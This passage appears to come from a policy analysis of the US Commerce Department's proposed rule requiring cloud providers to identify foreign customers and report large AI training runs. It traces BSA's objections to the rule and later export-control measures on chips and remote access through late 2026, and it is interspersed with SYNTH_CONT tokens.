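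BSA assumed that the questions about security practices and past incidents concern the customer. BIS did not specify whose practices it meant. If it meant the provider's, the provider could answer, although it would be odd to ask a company that rents out machines about past thefts of model weights. BSA's reading is more natural, but BIS should have made its meaning clear.

BSA asked BIS to remove "these requirements" without saying how many it meant. Removing all the questions about the training run would have been excessive, because a provider knows which chips it is renting out and can estimate the maximum number of operations. It would have been enough to require only what the provider already knows and let it pass on the customer's answers without vouching for them. BSA had better grounds for objecting to Commerce's power to demand any further information about "activities or risks" to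 national security, because that power has no clear limit.

### Rules in other countries

BSA wanted the US to develop an international framework with the European Union and other partners while it finalized the rule. Under that framework, developers would report their compute to their home governments, which would share the information with one another. Feldgoise and Dohmen went further and advised BIS not to implement the AI provisions until it had persuaded allies to adopt similar ones. Otherwise, they argued, both good and bad developers would have a reason to move to cloud companies outside the US, where BIS could not monitor them. They also thought BIS had not explained clearly enough what risk it was monitoring for.

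BSA's advice would have protected American providers from losing business, but until the allies agreed, which could have taken years, the US would have learned nothing from these reports about foreign developers already using American machines. A trial with a high threshold would have affected few customers and might have shown whether they really left.

BSA's framework has a different gap. It works for a developer in France, whose government would probably share what it learned with the US. But a developer in China would report to the Chinese government, which has little reason to share the information, and American officials would most want to know about those training runs. SIIA's proposal to limit the reports to countries of concern would cover them. The two ideas fit together fairly well, since developers in allied countries could report at home and the rest could report to the US.

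## What became of the rule, May 2024 to December 2026

BIS appears to have neither finalized nor withdrawn the proposed rule. When the comment period closed on April 29, 2024, the Biden administration had less than nine months left in office. *BSA’s Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers* (Friedman, 2024) counts nearly 500 comments on the proposal. Commerce had taken 27 months to turn 21 comments on its 2021 notice into a proposal, so Biden's officials may have run out of time. Trump's officials then had almost two years to complete a rule that Trump had ordered, but they seem not to have acted on it.

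Both administrations instead tried to limit foreign use of American computing mainly through export controls on chips. Some of these controls gave cloud companies duties much like those BSA had commented on.

### A proposal left pending

The evidence that the rule is still pending is fairly good up to spring 2026 and weaker after that. In May 2026, AGORA, a database of AI laws run by Georgetown's CSET, still listed the Department of Commerce rule as proposed, although its editors had last copied the text in March 2025. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that tracks the White House's pre-publication reviews of major rules, recorded a review of the 2024 proposal but none of a final version.

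A law firm's advice from October 2026 also hints that BIS had not issued a final rule on identifying cloud customers. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) told data center developers to check who their cloud customers were and what they wanted the machines for, and referred them to BIS's list of warning signs about advanced chips. If BIS had issued a final rule, the firm would probably have cited it there. BIS could have quietly withdrawn the rule in the second half of 2026, but the rule was most likely still a proposal at the start of December.

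Leaving the proposed rule pending has few consequences for Commerce. A proposed rule isn't binding, and Trump's 2021 order set a deadline for proposing regulations but not for finishing them. But the order also gave Commerce the power to cut foreign hackers off from American servers through "special measures," which it can't use until the customer identification rules are final. Because of the delay, it still could not use that power nearly six years later.

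### What Trump revoked and what he kept

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. It takes up one line in a list of dozens of revoked orders, published in the Federal Register (2025), most of them on subjects such as diversity programs, immigration, public health and climate. Trump gave no separate reason for including the AI order, and nothing in the document suggests that cloud reporting, or objections to it, influenced the decision.

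The revocation did not automatically cancel the proposed rule. Trump told two White House policy directors to review everything the government had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate." That review could cover the AI training reports and the reseller duties, because both came from Biden's order.

BIS might still be able to save the reseller duties. Trump's 2021 order lets Commerce issue whatever rules are necessary to carry out the order's purposes, and in it Trump complained about hackers who hide behind resellers. The AI reports would be much harder to justify on that basis, since most companies that train large models are not involved in hacking. BIS would still have to deal with the Stored Communications Act.

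The rest of the rule still has its legal basis. Trump's 2021 order was not on the list of revocations, and the emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which the president must renew every year, remains in effect. Trump's renewal notice of March 24, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) lists the 2021 order among the steps taken under the emergency and identifies only Biden's AI order as revoked. The renewal lasts through April 1, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026).

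Two later cybersecurity orders changed the sanctions authorized under the same national emergency as the proposed rule. Four days before leaving office, Biden rewrote the criteria for freezing the assets of people involved in cyberattacks, adding ransomware attacks, among other things (White House, *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2025). In June 2025, Trump limited those sanctions to foreigners. The sanctions give the government another way to act against a hacker it has already identified, but they don't help it find out who rented a server.

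BIS could therefore still finish the customer identification rules without the AI reporting rules, roughly the separation BSA requested. This may also be close to what BIS originally planned. Chemical Facility Security News reported that BIS sent its draft to the White House on August 16, 2023, about eleven weeks before Biden signed the AI order. That fall, the government's description of the draft mentioned only Trump's order. BIS presumably added the AI provisions while the White House was reviewing the draft.

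If BIS resumes work on the rule, most of BSA's other requests will matter again, because they concern parts of it that do not depend on Biden's order.

### Other ways to watch or restrict foreign customers

The later measures differ in who has to do the work and how much computing triggers it.

| Measure | Who checks or reports | Whose computing | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule, January 2024 | Cloud providers report to Commerce | All foreign customers training covered models | Left for later |
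| BIS proposal, September 2024 | AI developers report to BIS | American developers | 10^26 operations, or a cluster capable of more than 10^20 per second |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Cloud providers question customers | Developers based outside the US and 18 allies | 10^26 operations |
| Chip rule, January 2026 | Chip buyers check remote users, and license applicants list them for BIS | Users linked to eight places, including China and Russia | None stated for the list |
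| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Companies that ship or hold chips get a license | Companies based in countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau | 12 million units of processing performance, or about 750 chips |

In September 2024, BIS proposed that American developers of the largest models report to it every quarter. This resembled BSA's suggestion that developers report for themselves, and BIS used the 10^26 figure that BSA had offered as an example. But Biden's 2023 order already contained both the figure and the idea of developer reports, so the resemblance is not evidence that BSA influenced BIS. Because the proposed duty applied only to Americans, a French company renting American servers would have had nothing to report, so the proposal would not have replaced § 7.308. Like § 7.308, the proposal lost the presidential order behind it in January 2025.

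### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of the most capable unpublished models. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026), the rule was also meant to restrict China's access to computing power in offshore data centers.

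The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), added a warning sign for cloud providers to BIS's guidance on export customers. It applied when a provider planned to help train a model above the threshold for a company based outside the US and its listed allies. BIS saw a substantial risk that the customer would send the finished weights abroad without a license, which could make the provider an accomplice. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to apply.

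This was a much lighter duty than § 7.308. A provider could meet it with a question and a warning, without giving the government any customer records, so the Stored Communications Act was hardly an obstacle. It also had a definite threshold and did not apply to developers from listed allies. BSA would probably have preferred it to the 2024 proposal, at least for AI training. Its weakness, shared with BSA's own self-reporting plan, was that a customer could lie about what it would do with the model.

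On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, so providers never had to use the warning sign. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* pointed out that a rescission would leave the US with no export control on providing IaaS, and compared this to throwing out a toaster before buying a new one.

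A year later, the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded that Commerce's non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce had argued that the announcement only described how it would use its discretion. GAO replied that a blanket instruction not to enforce changed companies' obligations in practice.

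Commerce also drafted a rule that would have required US approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, but withdrew it in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

### Customer checks as a condition of buying chips

In January 2026, BIS set conditions for licenses to export certain AI chips to China. The version in the Federal Register (2026) requires the company receiving the chips to run "rigorous" checks to prevent unauthorized remote use. The text that the Federal Register released for public inspection also requires the license applicant to give BIS a list of remote users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or who have a parent company based there.

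BIS thus obtained something like the customer lists that BSA had opposed, but only for a small group of chip buyers. It had more leverage this time because a company that wants a license has to answer BIS's questions. Under the 2024 proposal, BIS would have collected information about customers who were already free to rent American servers. Restricting the list to particular countries also resembles what SIIA and other trade associations had suggested for AI reports.

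These conditions did not apply to a data center that already had its chips and needed no new license. BIS had concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion, and repeated in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not legally import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given BIS explicit authority over remote access but left it to decide who had to check customers and at what threshold.

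### The November 2026 rule

BIS then used its existing powers to restrict remote access by regulating the chips rather than the cloud service. Under the rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, a company needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also applies when a data center that already has the chips starts providing significant computing power to such customers.

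That threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold. At 40 percent of maximum speed, those 750 chips would take more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations in BSA's example. At $2 per chip-hour, renting them would cost about $13 million a year, compared with $139 million for one training run of that size.

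The number is low partly because the rule has a different purpose. BSA wanted a threshold that would identify unusually powerful models worldwide. The November rule is meant to deny computing power to companies that the US doesn't want to have it, whatever they use it for, so nobody has to distinguish training from other heavy use.

The threshold also appears to count together all such customers of a data center and of any other data centers linked to it. Ten Chinese companies renting 80 chips each would exceed it. An operator near the limit has to find out where the parent companies of even fairly small customers are based and, as under § 7.308, can't avoid this by choosing not to ask. In effect, the rule requires a form of customer identification, although it covers companies' headquarters rather than the individuals who own them.

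BSA had worried that burdens on American providers would drive customers to foreign competitors. The November rule reduces that risk because it ties the license requirement to the chips, so a Singaporean cloud company using the same controlled chips needs the same license. But the penalties are no better for BSA's members than those in the 2024 proposal, since willful violations of export controls carry the same maximum fine and prison term that BSA had asked BIS to remove.

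Nothing links these choices to BSA's comments. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not the agency that had received BSA's filing, wrote the rule and directed its release. BIS said the rule was meant to prevent companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centers in third countries. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) described it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

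The rule may still change, as BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. Data centers that were already serving these customers above the threshold have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a license. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers to be among the main issues for industry. The rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights, so the 2025 warning sign for cloud providers no longer refers to anything.

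The November rule also seems to leave out data centers in the United States. BIS's export regulations cover shipments out of the country and transfers within or between foreign countries, but not chips that an American company buys and keeps in the United States. A Chinese developer that rents 100,000 chips in Virginia would probably not trigger the license requirement. Section 7.308 would have required the provider to report that developer to Commerce if the developer was training a covered model.
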